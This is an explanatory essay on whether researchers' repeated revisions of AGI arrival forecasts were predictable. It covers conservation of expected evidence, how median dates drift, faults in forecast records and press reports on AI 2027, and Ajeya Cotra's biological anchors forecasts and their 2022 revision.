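# Were the repeated revisions of individual AGI forecasts predictable?

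## When is a change of forecast a sign of bad reasoning?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that does nearly all cognitive work as well as people do. There is no settled method for predicting when it will arrive, but several researchers have published forecasts and, since 2020, publicly revised them, often in the same direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved his date from around 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by the end of 2022. His colleague Eli Lifland went from about 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved hers from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). By January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates later, to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035 respectively, according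 to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported a slight move earlier. When a forecaster repeatedly moves a date earlier, it raises the question of why she did not make the whole change at once.

These dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. Kokotajlo's median of 2027 therefore left half of his probability on later dates. A forecaster's credence in a claim is the probability she gives it, such as 35% that the event happens by the end of 2036. The event differs from person to person. The AI Futures Project forecasts what it calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), AI that changes the world about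 as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Conservation of expected evidence

The suspicion that a forecaster should have moved all at once has a precise form. In Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) it appears as a law of probability: today's credence must equal the average of the credences one expects to hold after seeing new evidence. Let H be the claim (say, that AGI exists by the end of 2036) and let E be some observation that may or may not turn up. The law of total probability splits H into the cases where E turns up and the cases where it does not:

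P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

Here P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. For someone who revises correctly, it is also the credence she will hold once she has seen E. The right-hand side of the second line is therefore an average of the two credences she might end up with, each counted according to how likely she is to end up there. Subtract P(H) from both sides and the same fact takes another shape:

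0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)] × P(not-E)

A forecaster who reasons well should expect her forecast to change by zero on average. Suppose she gives AGI by 2036 a 40% chance, and thinks it 70% likely that next year's models will be impressive. If impressive models would raise her forecast to 46%, disappointing ones must lower it to 26%, because a 70% chance of gaining 6 points must cancel a 30% chance of losing 14. She cannot plan to raise her forecast on good news and leave it unchanged on bad news. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest in 1631 who heard the confessions of condemned witches and noticed that their accusers took both fear and calm as proof of guilt. The accusers were wrong because, if calm is evidence of guilt, fear has to be evidence of innocence.

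A forecaster does not get one observation, of course, but a stream of them. Write p(t) for her credence at time t. Applying the rule at every step gives

E[ p(t+1), given everything known at t ] = p(t)

where E[ ] now stands for an expected value. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale: its expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves this way. So does the belief in a small example from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, where someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%. A first head takes her to 50%, a first tail takes her to zero, and the average of 50 and zero is 25.

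The property fixes the average change and little else. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a credence in AI catastrophe that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100%. This takes about 2,500 steps on average, or four or five revisions a week over ten years. A reply in the same thread describes someone who also starts at 50% but thinks the catastrophe could come without warning in any week of the next ten years. Her typical weekly change is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both sets of forecasts satisfy the property, so the number of revisions or their typical size is, by itself, weak evidence of how well a forecaster reasons.

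### Why a steady trend can be sound

A sound reasoner can sometimes predict which way her forecast will move, as long as the average change she expects is zero. People often misremember the rule as saying that she can never predict the direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith corrected this in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Suppose you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election, and you are about to open the newspaper that will tell you for certain. You should be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise. But you shouldn't raise it beforehand, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall from 99% to zero. A 99% chance of gaining one point and a 1% chance of losing 99 points average out to zero.

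*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis 2023) argues that even a rational forecaster's updates normally have a predictable direction. In its example, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Because he is the favourite, the next piece of news is more likely to be good for him than bad. Suppose good news would move her forecast to 63% and bad news would move it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average stays at 60%, but her forecast will rise more often than it falls. Forecasts for questions with a deadline can also move predictably. If a head of state could die on any day, each day he survives slightly lowers the chance that he dies before the end of the year, so a competent forecaster will lower her estimate week after week.

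Lewis was partly answering a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and contrasted them with a better reasoner, whose beliefs wander at random. His contrast is too strong as a general test of rationality, because a martingale need not look like random wandering. But people who react too slowly to evidence also produce steady one-way records, probably more often than sound reasoners do, so such a record is some evidence of slowness, though not proof.

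If a forecaster's current credence determines the likely direction of the next change, then someone who gives AGI by some date only a 15% chance should, on most kinds of evidence, expect that number to fall. Carlsmith similarly says that people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to worry less as time passes, and that if they worry more and more, something may have gone wrong.

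He allows exceptions that matter here. In one, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat on a river and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles down. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign to that effect one mile down. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your overall credence in dying is therefore 8%. You also expect, with 80% probability, to see no sign at one mile, which would raise that credence to 10%. You can thus correctly predict that you will probably become more worried about dying, even though you will probably survive.

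Carlsmith thinks that some reasonable views of AI have this form. Suppose someone thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2070, sees a small risk that it kills everyone, and doubts that good evidence about the size of that risk will come early. As AGI gets visibly closer each year, she grows somewhat more worried. Her worry drops away only near the end, when the danger turns out to be small. The argument depends on the evidence about the danger arriving late. If she could learn much about it well before AGI came, her worry might start falling far sooner.

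The same structure can apply to arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster has a 40% credence in AGI by 2036 and thinks that in each of the next five years there is a 10% chance that progress stalls, which would reduce her credence to zero. Each year without a stall raises her credence, to 44%, 49%, 55%, 61% and finally 68%. The chance of getting through all five years without a stall is 0.9^5, or 59%. More often than not, then, she will publish five revisions in a row towards earlier AGI without having made any mistake. Cotra described a mild version of this in 2022. Her method had assumed that scaling up deep learning would probably keep working, and she counted the fact that it had kept working for two more years as a modest reason for more confidence.

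### How far a credence may be expected to rise

Predictable rises are possible, but they have a ceiling. Call today's credence p, and let q be the probability that it will at some point reach k times its present size. Suppose we stop following the forecaster at the moment she gets there. In the cases where she gets there her credence is at least k × p, and in all the other cases it is at least zero, because no probability is negative. The average over all cases is therefore at least q × k × p. By conservation of expected evidence that average has to equal p, and so

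q × k × p ≤ p, which gives q ≤ 1/k

A sound reasoner should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence in something will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The most extreme case is going from 5% to certainty, which, as Augenblick and Rabin remark, can happen with a probability of only 5%. The forecaster in the example of the wall sits exactly on the limit: her credence grows by a factor of about 1.69, and 1 divided by 1.69 is 59%. (The bound applies to credences, which cannot go above 100%; median dates have no such fixed scale and behave differently.)

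When a credence is very small, the bound restricts even tiny increases. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it is a tenfold increase, so the person should have been at least 90% sure it would never happen. Carlsmith applies this to David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of AI risk, who once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%. Anyone with that credence should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of it ever reaching 0.2%. The bound also applies to very high credences. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

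The waterfall example justifies only a small increase for the same reason. Someone who passes the one-mile point without seeing a sign has grounds for going from 8% to 10%. If she goes to 50% instead, her earlier beliefs implied at most a 16% chance that she would ever reach that figure. Either she has learned something surprising about waterfalls, or the 8% was badly thought out.

Carlsmith uses himself as an example of the second possibility. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced, agentic AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 8%, so he was committed to being roughly 92% confident of survival once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing a machine that could out-think people in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised that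 he expected to be much more worried than an 8% risk would warrant. Soon after publishing, he more than doubled his estimate, a change he should have considered less than 50% likely beforehand. He writes that the evidence of those months may have justified the change, but that he may simply have been wrong before.

His explanation is that people answer questions about distant machines with a gut feeling formed before they have seen them. Suppose you are 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable, and that seeing such a model would lead you to put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, against 10% if it disappointed. Your estimate today should be 42%. But the model feels abstract, so you guess that seeing it would move you to only 20%, which makes your estimate today 18%. When the model comes out, you jump to 50%, even though it is as capable as you expected, because you misjudged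 how you would respond to it.

This diagnosis works only if the later self is the better judge, and Carlsmith admits that it may not be. Someone with a fear of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once she has boarded, but that gives her no reason to raise it today. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI mainly because that self will have seen more. This seems right, although a forecaster who expects to be swayed only by her friends' enthusiasm has less reason to defer to her future self.

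The rule also gives no one a reason to stick to an old number. Carlsmith advises somebody who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now to admit the error and say 10%. He also doubts that people have the full set of conditional probabilities that the mathematics assumes. A friend pressed for the odds that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10^50, and a second later one in 10^40. Under the rule, she should have thought a change that large less than one in a billion likely, but it shows only that she was making up numbers. AGI forecasts are less arbitrary than that, but they can still vary without new evidence. Cotra wrote that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different probabilities on different days and with different framings.

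The rule also applies only when the claim stays the same. In 2022, the first reason Cotra listed for her shorter timelines was that she now pictured a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, but two years later she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. Raising a credence because the bar is lower does not violate conservation of expected evidence.

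### What to ask of a forecaster's record

Checking whether the forecasts in any of these records moved mostly one way requires finding dated statements and confirming that they concern the same event. Memory is a poor guide, since the dramatic revisions are the ones people repeat.

Chance or sound learning could also produce a run of revisions in one direction. The forecaster waiting for a wall gets five rises in a row more often than not, and someone still learning how fast a trend is moving may revise in one direction for years. Lewis would settle such doubts by checking a forecaster's calibration over many questions, to see whether the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. But AGI is a single question, and it has not resolved. Evidence that other people later came round to a forecaster's view doesn't help much either. In Lewis's example, the consensus gives each of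 ten events a 90% chance, a bolder forecaster gives each 99%, and nine of them happen. The bolder forecaster seems to have been ahead of the crowd on those nine, but she scores worse than the consensus overall because her extra penalty for the one miss outweighs her gains on the nine hits.

The remaining question is whether the forecaster could have foreseen the change from what she knew at the time. We can't tell this from the number of revisions alone. Carlsmith changed his 5% soon after publishing it, and he needed no new evidence to see the problem. He could have divided 5 by 65 on the day the report came out and asked himself whether he believed the answer.

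## Which numbers in a forecaster's record can be tested?

Conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities, but most published AGI forecasts are median dates, which need not satisfy it. A forecaster can reason correctly and still expect her median date to move earlier by decades.

Her probabilities that AGI will exist by a fixed date, such as the end of 2036, do have to form a martingale.

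### How a sound forecaster's median can drift

Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive either in 2030, if present methods are enough, or in 2070, if they are not. She gives 45% to 2030 and 55% to 2070, so her median is 2070. She is waiting for news that she thinks is 80% likely to be mildly encouraging, which would raise her probability for 2030 to 52%, and 20% likely to be bad, which would lower it to 17%.

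| | Chance | Credence in AGI by 2030 | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 45% | 2070 | 2052 |
| After mildly good news | 80% | 52% | 2030 | 2049 |
| After bad news | 20% | 17% | 2070 | 2063 |
| Average after the news | | 45% | 2038 | 2052 |

Her credence has no drift, since 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 17 = 45. But she expects her median to fall by 32 years, from 2070 to an average of 2038. Good news raises her credence by 7 points, which takes it above 50% and moves her median 40 years earlier. Bad news lowers her credence by 28 points, but it was already below 50%, so her median stays at 2070.

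The median can also drift the other way. If she starts with 55% on 2030 and expects either mildly bad news (80% likely, taking her to 48%) or very good news (20% likely, taking her to 83%), her expected credence is still 55%, but she expects her median to move later by 32 years on average.

The mean date stays at 2052 on average because it is the two dates weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't drift as long as the probabilities don't. But means are of little use for AGI. As *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026) points out, anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has a mean date that is infinite or undefined. A forecaster could average over only the cases in which AGI arrives, but news that changes the chance of "never" also changes which cases she is averaging over, so this conditional mean can drift too. It would also depend heavily on the most distant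 dates. For example, the middle 80% of Lifland's forecast for superintelligence runs from 2028 to 2165, according to a comment on Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026).

Real forecasts include more than two possible dates, but some people have reasons to concentrate probability in the near future and spread the rest thinly over later years. A comment on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* gives one such reason. AI companies have been scaling up partly by spending more each year, and around 2030 they will no longer be able to keep increasing their spending, after which computing power can grow only as fast as chips improve. To the extent that transformative advances come from scaling, they are more likely before that point than after it. A forecaster who reasons this way and gives the early cluster a probability close to 50% is in roughly the same position as the one in the table.

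When the probability is spread more smoothly, the median moves less violently. For small changes,

shift in the median ≈ change in credence ÷ probability per year near the median

where a rise in credence moves the date earlier. Ord, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risks, breaks down Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for TED-AI by American presidential terms: 28% by the end of the current one in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. That is about 9 points a year around his median, so evidence worth 5 points would move his date by something like half a year. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has about a 20% chance in the next five years and a median of 2038, which is about 4 points a year in between. The same 5 points would move him by more than a year. Somebody with a median of 2070 and 1 point a year around it would move by five years.

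Evidence that barely shifts a near median causes a large revision to a distant one. If a forecaster's median moves from 2050 to 2030 in several steps, the biggest jumps in years will tend to come first, even if her credences changed at a steady pace.

### What passing time does to a date

Forecast dates also move when nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks, at the start of 2026, that AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance of getting through n years without it is 0.97^n, which falls to one half after about 23 years, so her median is late 2048. If a year passes with no AGI and no news that would change the 3%, her median is again about 23 years ahead, in late 2049. This effect, no-news lengthening, moves her median one year later for every uneventful year.

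Her fixed-date probabilities move as well. At the start of 2026 she gave AGI by the end of 2036 a 28.5% chance, and a year later, with one year fewer to go, she gives it 26.3%. The martingale property still holds, because at the start there was also a 3% chance that AGI would arrive during the year and send her credence to 100%:

0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 26.3 = 28.5

AGI has not arrived, so no existing record includes the jump to 100% that its arrival would cause. In these records, a sound forecaster who learns only that AGI has not arrived yet should slowly lower the probability of AGI by a given date and slowly push back the predicted arrival date.

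How quickly a forecaster's median moves later as time passes without AGI depends on how much probability she gave to the time that has just passed. If she gave it probability x, her new median is the date at which her old distribution reached 50% + x/2. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving about 10% to the coming year. A year without AGI would therefore move his median to about his old 55% point, more than half a year later. The forecaster with two possible dates gave no probability to the years before 2030, so her median doesn't change as those years pass.

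A date can also slip faster than the calendar. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, treats each year of AI research as a trial that might produce AGI, and lets every failure count as evidence that the problem is hard. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* shows how the yearly chances combine: multiply together the chances of no AGI in each year, given none before, and subtract the result from 1. In a simple version of Davidson's rule, a chance that begins at 1 in 33 falls to 1 in 34 after one failed year and 1 in 35 after two. The median starts 32 years ahead, and after a failed year it is 33 years ahead, so the date has slipped by two years. (Davidson also tries counting a trial for every 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. On that version, a year of rapid growth without AGI contains many failures.)

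A forecaster who keeps the same date as the years pass is therefore implicitly moving her forecast sooner. If in 2036 the forecaster who began with 3% a year still says late 2048, she has 13 years left to reach 50%, so her yearly chance must have risen to about 5.3%. This matters for people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who have kept the same dates for many years.

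The reverse mistake is to infer a change of mind when a forecast date has moved back only by the amount of time that has passed. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* found it "suspicious" that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast something like AGI in two to three years and gave the same forecast 20 months later. That isn't suspicious by itself. If AGI has a constant 24% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, the median is always two and a half years away, and someone who believed this should have thought it 63% likely that 20 months would pass without AGI. This defence is weaker for Amodei because, as Ord quotes him, he said in February 2025 that systems of this kind would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Someone that sure of a deadline should usually shorten their estimate of the remaining time as the deadline approaches.

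### The faults of real records

The list of past forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 is unusually clear about which entries are guesses. But it mixes several kinds of number, so some of the changes between entries could come from switching from one kind to another.

The event being forecast sometimes changes between entries. Kokotajlo's entry for early 2020 gives a median of about 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. His entry for November 2020 gives a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030. If he expected that point to come some years before AGI, his date for AGI moved by less than the 20 years between the two forecasts. The group has also replaced one of its milestones, the superhuman coder, with the automated coder, which it describes as somewhat weaker. Joining the forecasts for these two milestones into one series creates a shift towards earlier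 dates that doesn't reflect a change of view.

The assumptions behind a forecast can change while its name stays the same. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* announced that the group's forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group's earlier documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had not been allowing for them. Removing that allowance makes a forecast date earlier. The update reported slightly earlier dates, and the new assumption probably had only a small effect on them, but a reader cannot tell how small without knowing what each forecaster had assumed before.

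Some medians are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40% by the same year. The list turns these into medians of "maybe" 2070 and 2050. He reported a rise of 10 percentage points, and the size of the resulting fall in the median depends on the shape assumed for the rest of his distribution. If the yearly chance is constant, the medians are about 2061 and 2047, which are 14 years apart rather than 20.

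Rounding can create or hide small changes in a forecast. When a forecast named only a year, Lifland plotted it at the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's median in August 2025 was the end of 2029, plotted as 2030.0. In November he said "around 2030", plotted as 2030.5. That half-year difference may only reflect a change of phrasing. From late 2022 to January 2025 he gave 2027 each time, but his forecast could have moved from the beginning of that year to the end without changing the recorded number.

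A model's output can also differ from what its author believes. In April 2025 Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. He had chosen a later date because he thought the model might contain unknown mistakes, and he now thinks he was right to. By January 2026 he was adjusting a newer model's dates, adding about a year and a half for the automated coder and subtracting about the same for TED-AI. A record that takes the model's figure one year and Lifland's own the next could show a revision of more than a year that he never made.

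Even the model's output can refer to two different numbers. A modeller can run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and take the median result, or set every input to its median and run the model once. Suppose AGI requires three steps in a row, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so a single run with median inputs gives three years. But all three steps take one year only 22% of the time, and the median total is seven years.

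Finally, people tend to report a forecast when it has changed. Lifland's list has no entries between July 2022, when his median was about 2050, and January 2024, when it was 2038, and he says he forgets exactly why he moved. He may have made one large revision in that time or several smaller ones, perhaps not all in the same direction. If a forecaster announces every big move towards an earlier date but no small moves back, her record will show only the earlier dates, even though her credences moved both ways. The AI Futures Project now intends to publish updates regularly, which should help because forecasts will then appear even when little has changed.

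### The press reports on AI 2027

In January 2026 several newspapers reported a revision that combined a number of these faults. The forecast came from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon produce superhuman systems. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published in April 2025, and that they kept the original year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change".

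A mode is the single most likely year. AGI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which puts the mode earlier than the median, sometimes by several years. In the distribution that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's mode is 2028 and his median is 2030, and he gives only a 27% chance that TED-AI will have arrived by 2028. The other members of the *AI 2027* team had later medians than Kokotajlo, and Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that progress would be faster in only about a fifth of possible futures.

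At the end of 2025 the group released a new forecasting model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, then reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. It compared the old date for autonomous coding, 2027, with a new one in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project replied that the Guardian and other outlets had compared its old mode with the result of a single run of its new model, with every input set to its median. Those inputs were Lifland's, which the group's website displayed by default, so the articles had attributed to Kokotajlo a date calculated from a colleague's assumptions. The Washington Post instead compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

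Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. The newspapers had the direction right, but they measured from his old mode instead of his old median, so the revision they reported included the gap between the two.

The group accepted some of the blame, because it had not presented its old medians or new mode prominently. But Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to the scenario in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The Guardian's article itself called 2027 a "most likely" guess, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer at publication. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's reply, the group wrote to every outlet. Only one answered, and it denied that its article contained any error.

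### Preparing a record

Before testing a record for predictable drift, it is worth doing five things to it.

1. Choose one event and one definition of it. Leave out statements about other events, or convert them with an allowance that the forecaster stated at the time. In April 2025, for example, Lifland added one year to his date for the superhuman coder to get his date for AGI.

2. Keep only what the forecaster gave as her own view. Model outputs and modes can go in separate columns, but they should never fill a gap among the medians.

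3. Express everything as probabilities for fixed dates. Lifland said in July 2022 that he gave about 20% by 2036, and that can go in as it stands. A median of 2050 goes in as "50% by 2050". Getting from there to a probability for 2036 means assuming a shape for the whole distribution, so try several plausible shapes and trust only conclusions that hold for all of them.

4. Note when she made each statement, and how precisely she put it. "In three years" means nothing without a starting date, and "2030" may cover anything from January to December. Treat a period of silence as missing data. She may have changed her mind during it and changed it back.

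5. Remove the expected effect of passing time. If she gave probability p to AGI by the chosen date, and x of that belonged to the period that has now passed without it, then with no other news her credence should have become (p − x) / (1 − x). Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution gave 63% by January 2033, with about 10% in the first year. After a year without AGI or other news he should say 59%. If he still says 63%, count that as a revision of 4 points towards sooner.

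## How did Ajeya Cotra's forecasts change after the biological anchors report?

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors* for Open Philanthropy and posted a draft on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. The report presented a model whose parts other people could inspect and change. She explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, that she made transformative AI measurable by requiring economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

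### How the 2020 method works

The method estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train a transformative system. Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. A transformative system would presumably need far more, but the amount developers could afford was growing every year.

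She started with the computation that training would need if developers had only the methods of 2020. Her main guess was that the system must do about as much computation per second as a human brain, which fixes the size of the model. She then used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, to estimate how many examples a model of that size needs. Multiplying gives

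training computation ≈ computation per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length. When a model is learning to predict the next word, each prediction can be checked immediately, so each example takes about a second. A model learning to master a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics might have to work for hours or weeks before anyone can tell how well it did. If an example takes an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much computation.

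Cotra didn't know which horizon length was right, so she spread her probability over short, medium and long ones, and over some stranger anchors. The largest of these counted all the computation that animal brains have done during evolution. Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the extremes roughly cancel out, so the forecast hardly changes if you keep only the human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days.

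Three more inputs determine how fast the requirement comes within reach. Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed, and Cotra assumed, from thin evidence, that it would halve the requirement about every two and a half years. A dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, by her estimate, and would buy twice as much every two and a half years. Finally, she projected the amount that the largest training run would cost with a simple trend line. For any year y,

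computation needed in y = computation needed with 2020 methods ÷ 2^((y − 2020) / 2.5)

computation affordable in y = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar in y

and the probability for that year is the probability that the first quantity is no larger than the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run in 2040 costs $10 billion. The computation a dollar buys doubles eight times between 2020 and 2040, a 256-fold increase, so the run gets 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP. Algorithms also become 256 times more efficient, which makes the run equivalent to 6.6 × 10^31 FLOP of training with 2020 methods. If 40% of Cotra's distribution for the required training compute lies below that figure, the model gives a 40% probability by 2040. Repeating the calculation for every year produces a probability curve.

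In the report's model, the probability that someone could afford to train a transformative AI system reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and almost 80% in 2100. Someone would still have to train it. The probability stays well below 100% because Cotra gave only an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 would work if developers scaled them up to a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Her own forecast was close to the model's, with a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

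According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected the computation that developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that rate, a tenfold error anywhere in the calculation moves the forecast date by a little under two years. If spending stops growing and only prices and algorithms improve, the same error moves the date by about four years.

### The revision of August 2022

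Two years after finishing most of the work on the report, Cotra published new numbers.

| Credence in transformative AI | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Her probability for 2036 went from 15% to 35%, and her probability for 2050 from 50% to 60%. She expressed the first change as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable some evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. To find it, turn each credence into odds and divide:

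(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

On her reading, what she had observed and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. For 2050, the ratio was only 1.5. A factor of three isn't enormous, since seven independent considerations that each favoured the earlier date by a ratio of 1.17 would produce it.

The rise from 15% to 35% also doesn't show by itself that Cotra's forecasting was flawed. By the ceiling on expected rises, she should have thought in 2020 that her credence had at most a 43% chance of ever reaching 35%, so a sound forecaster could easily have made a revision this large.

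Several readers thought the new distribution had an odd shape, which is easier to see when the probability is divided by period.

| Period | Probability of arrival | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to 2026 | 10% | about 3 points |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.25 points |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3 points |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 3.75 points |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 1 point |

Readers questioned the dip in the late 2020s because they found it hard to see why transformative AI should be less likely in 2028 than in 2024. They suggested either halving the figure for 2026 or moving the 10% point to about 2028. Cotra agreed that the number looked a bit high and said she was tempted to move it, though she expected that intuition to change from day to day.

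The other complaint was about the sudden drop in yearly probability after 2040. Cotra left half of her probability for the years after 2040 but put only 10 points of it in the first decade, so if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, it would have a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. One reader thought the right figure was much higher. Cotra replied that it made sense for the probability to rise quickly and then more slowly, because AI companies could not keep raising their spending so fast. The reader accepted this but pointed out that a sharp drop at 2040 requires confidence that spending will slow at about that date, and that someone unsure of the date would smooth the curve. I think the reader was right. The objection barely affects the median, but it does make her figures for 2026 and for the years after 2040 less trustworthy than her 35% for 2036.

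### Her reasons for expecting it sooner

Cotra gave seven reasons, roughly in order of importance. A critic of the report later quoted her as saying that they came largely from thinking more and talking to people, and less from events in the world. Her list supports this, since the first four reasons all came from thinking and discussion.

Cotra's top reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. She now thought automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate science and everything else. For example, if human researchers would need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up the field tenfold would cut that to one year.

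How much of this was a change of mind depends on what she was forecasting. Under the definition she gave AXRP, the event is a tenfold acceleration of growth, and only her view of what would cause it had changed. Conservation of expected evidence then applies in full, because she could have followed the same reasoning in 2020. If she had instead begun to count the automation of AI research as the event itself, part of the ten-year move comes from forecasting a different event. Her post supports both readings, and we can't tell from her numbers which is right.

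One reader still doubted the reasoning because Cotra's example assumes that a shortage of human labour is what holds AI research back. Researchers also need computing power, especially for the largest experiments. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make the computers run faster, so it might speed up the field by much less than ten times.

Her second reason followed from the first. In 2020 she had thought that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Training it to do so would mean giving it many long tasks of the form "master this unfamiliar skill from scratch", and this had raised her median horizon length to several hours. Since then she had seen little evidence that such training needed less compute than before. EfficientZero learned video games from about two hours of play, but this did not persuade her, because a person needs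 perhaps 15 to 60 seconds to grasp what is going on in one.

Cotra changed her view that the first transformative models would need this ability. Coding models can learn from a huge amount of existing code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a paper on a biology experiment leaves out much of the thinking behind it. A model that learns slowly might therefore still be able to speed up AI research.

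Third, she gave separate weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Her shortest-horizon anchor in 2020 had covered horizons from one to 1,000 seconds, centred on about 32. A language model's horizon is about one second, so on this hypothesis training takes about 32 times less compute, which moves the expected date roughly three to six years earlier. She had thought of this possibility before but had not found it salient.

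The fourth reason was that she had projected trends in spending and research without accounting for their effects on each other. If AI products make money, companies will invest more in chips and algorithms, and progress will speed up. AI systems might also do some of the research. Carl Shulman had raised the point with her, and Tom Davidson was working out the details. The omission may have mattered a good deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI systems' contribution to improving AI, moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

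Only two of Cotra's reasons for changing her forecast were new evidence. One was that deep learning had kept improving with scale, which she had already thought 80% likely. Suppose that if scaling were eventually going to fail, there was a 25% chance that the failure would have been visible by 2022. Seeing no failure by then would raise the 80% to 84%, and would by itself raise a 15% forecast to about 16%.

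The other was that AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Cotra was unsure how much weight to give this and thought she might be giving it too little. Her method made no definite predictions about what models well short of a human brain could do, so it offered nothing to compare the results with. She likened the problem to asking how good at coding a mouse would be if people had bred it for millennia to write code. A reader added that the surprise came mostly from two of the four benchmarks, and that the record scores on those two came from combining fairly simple techniques with massive computation.

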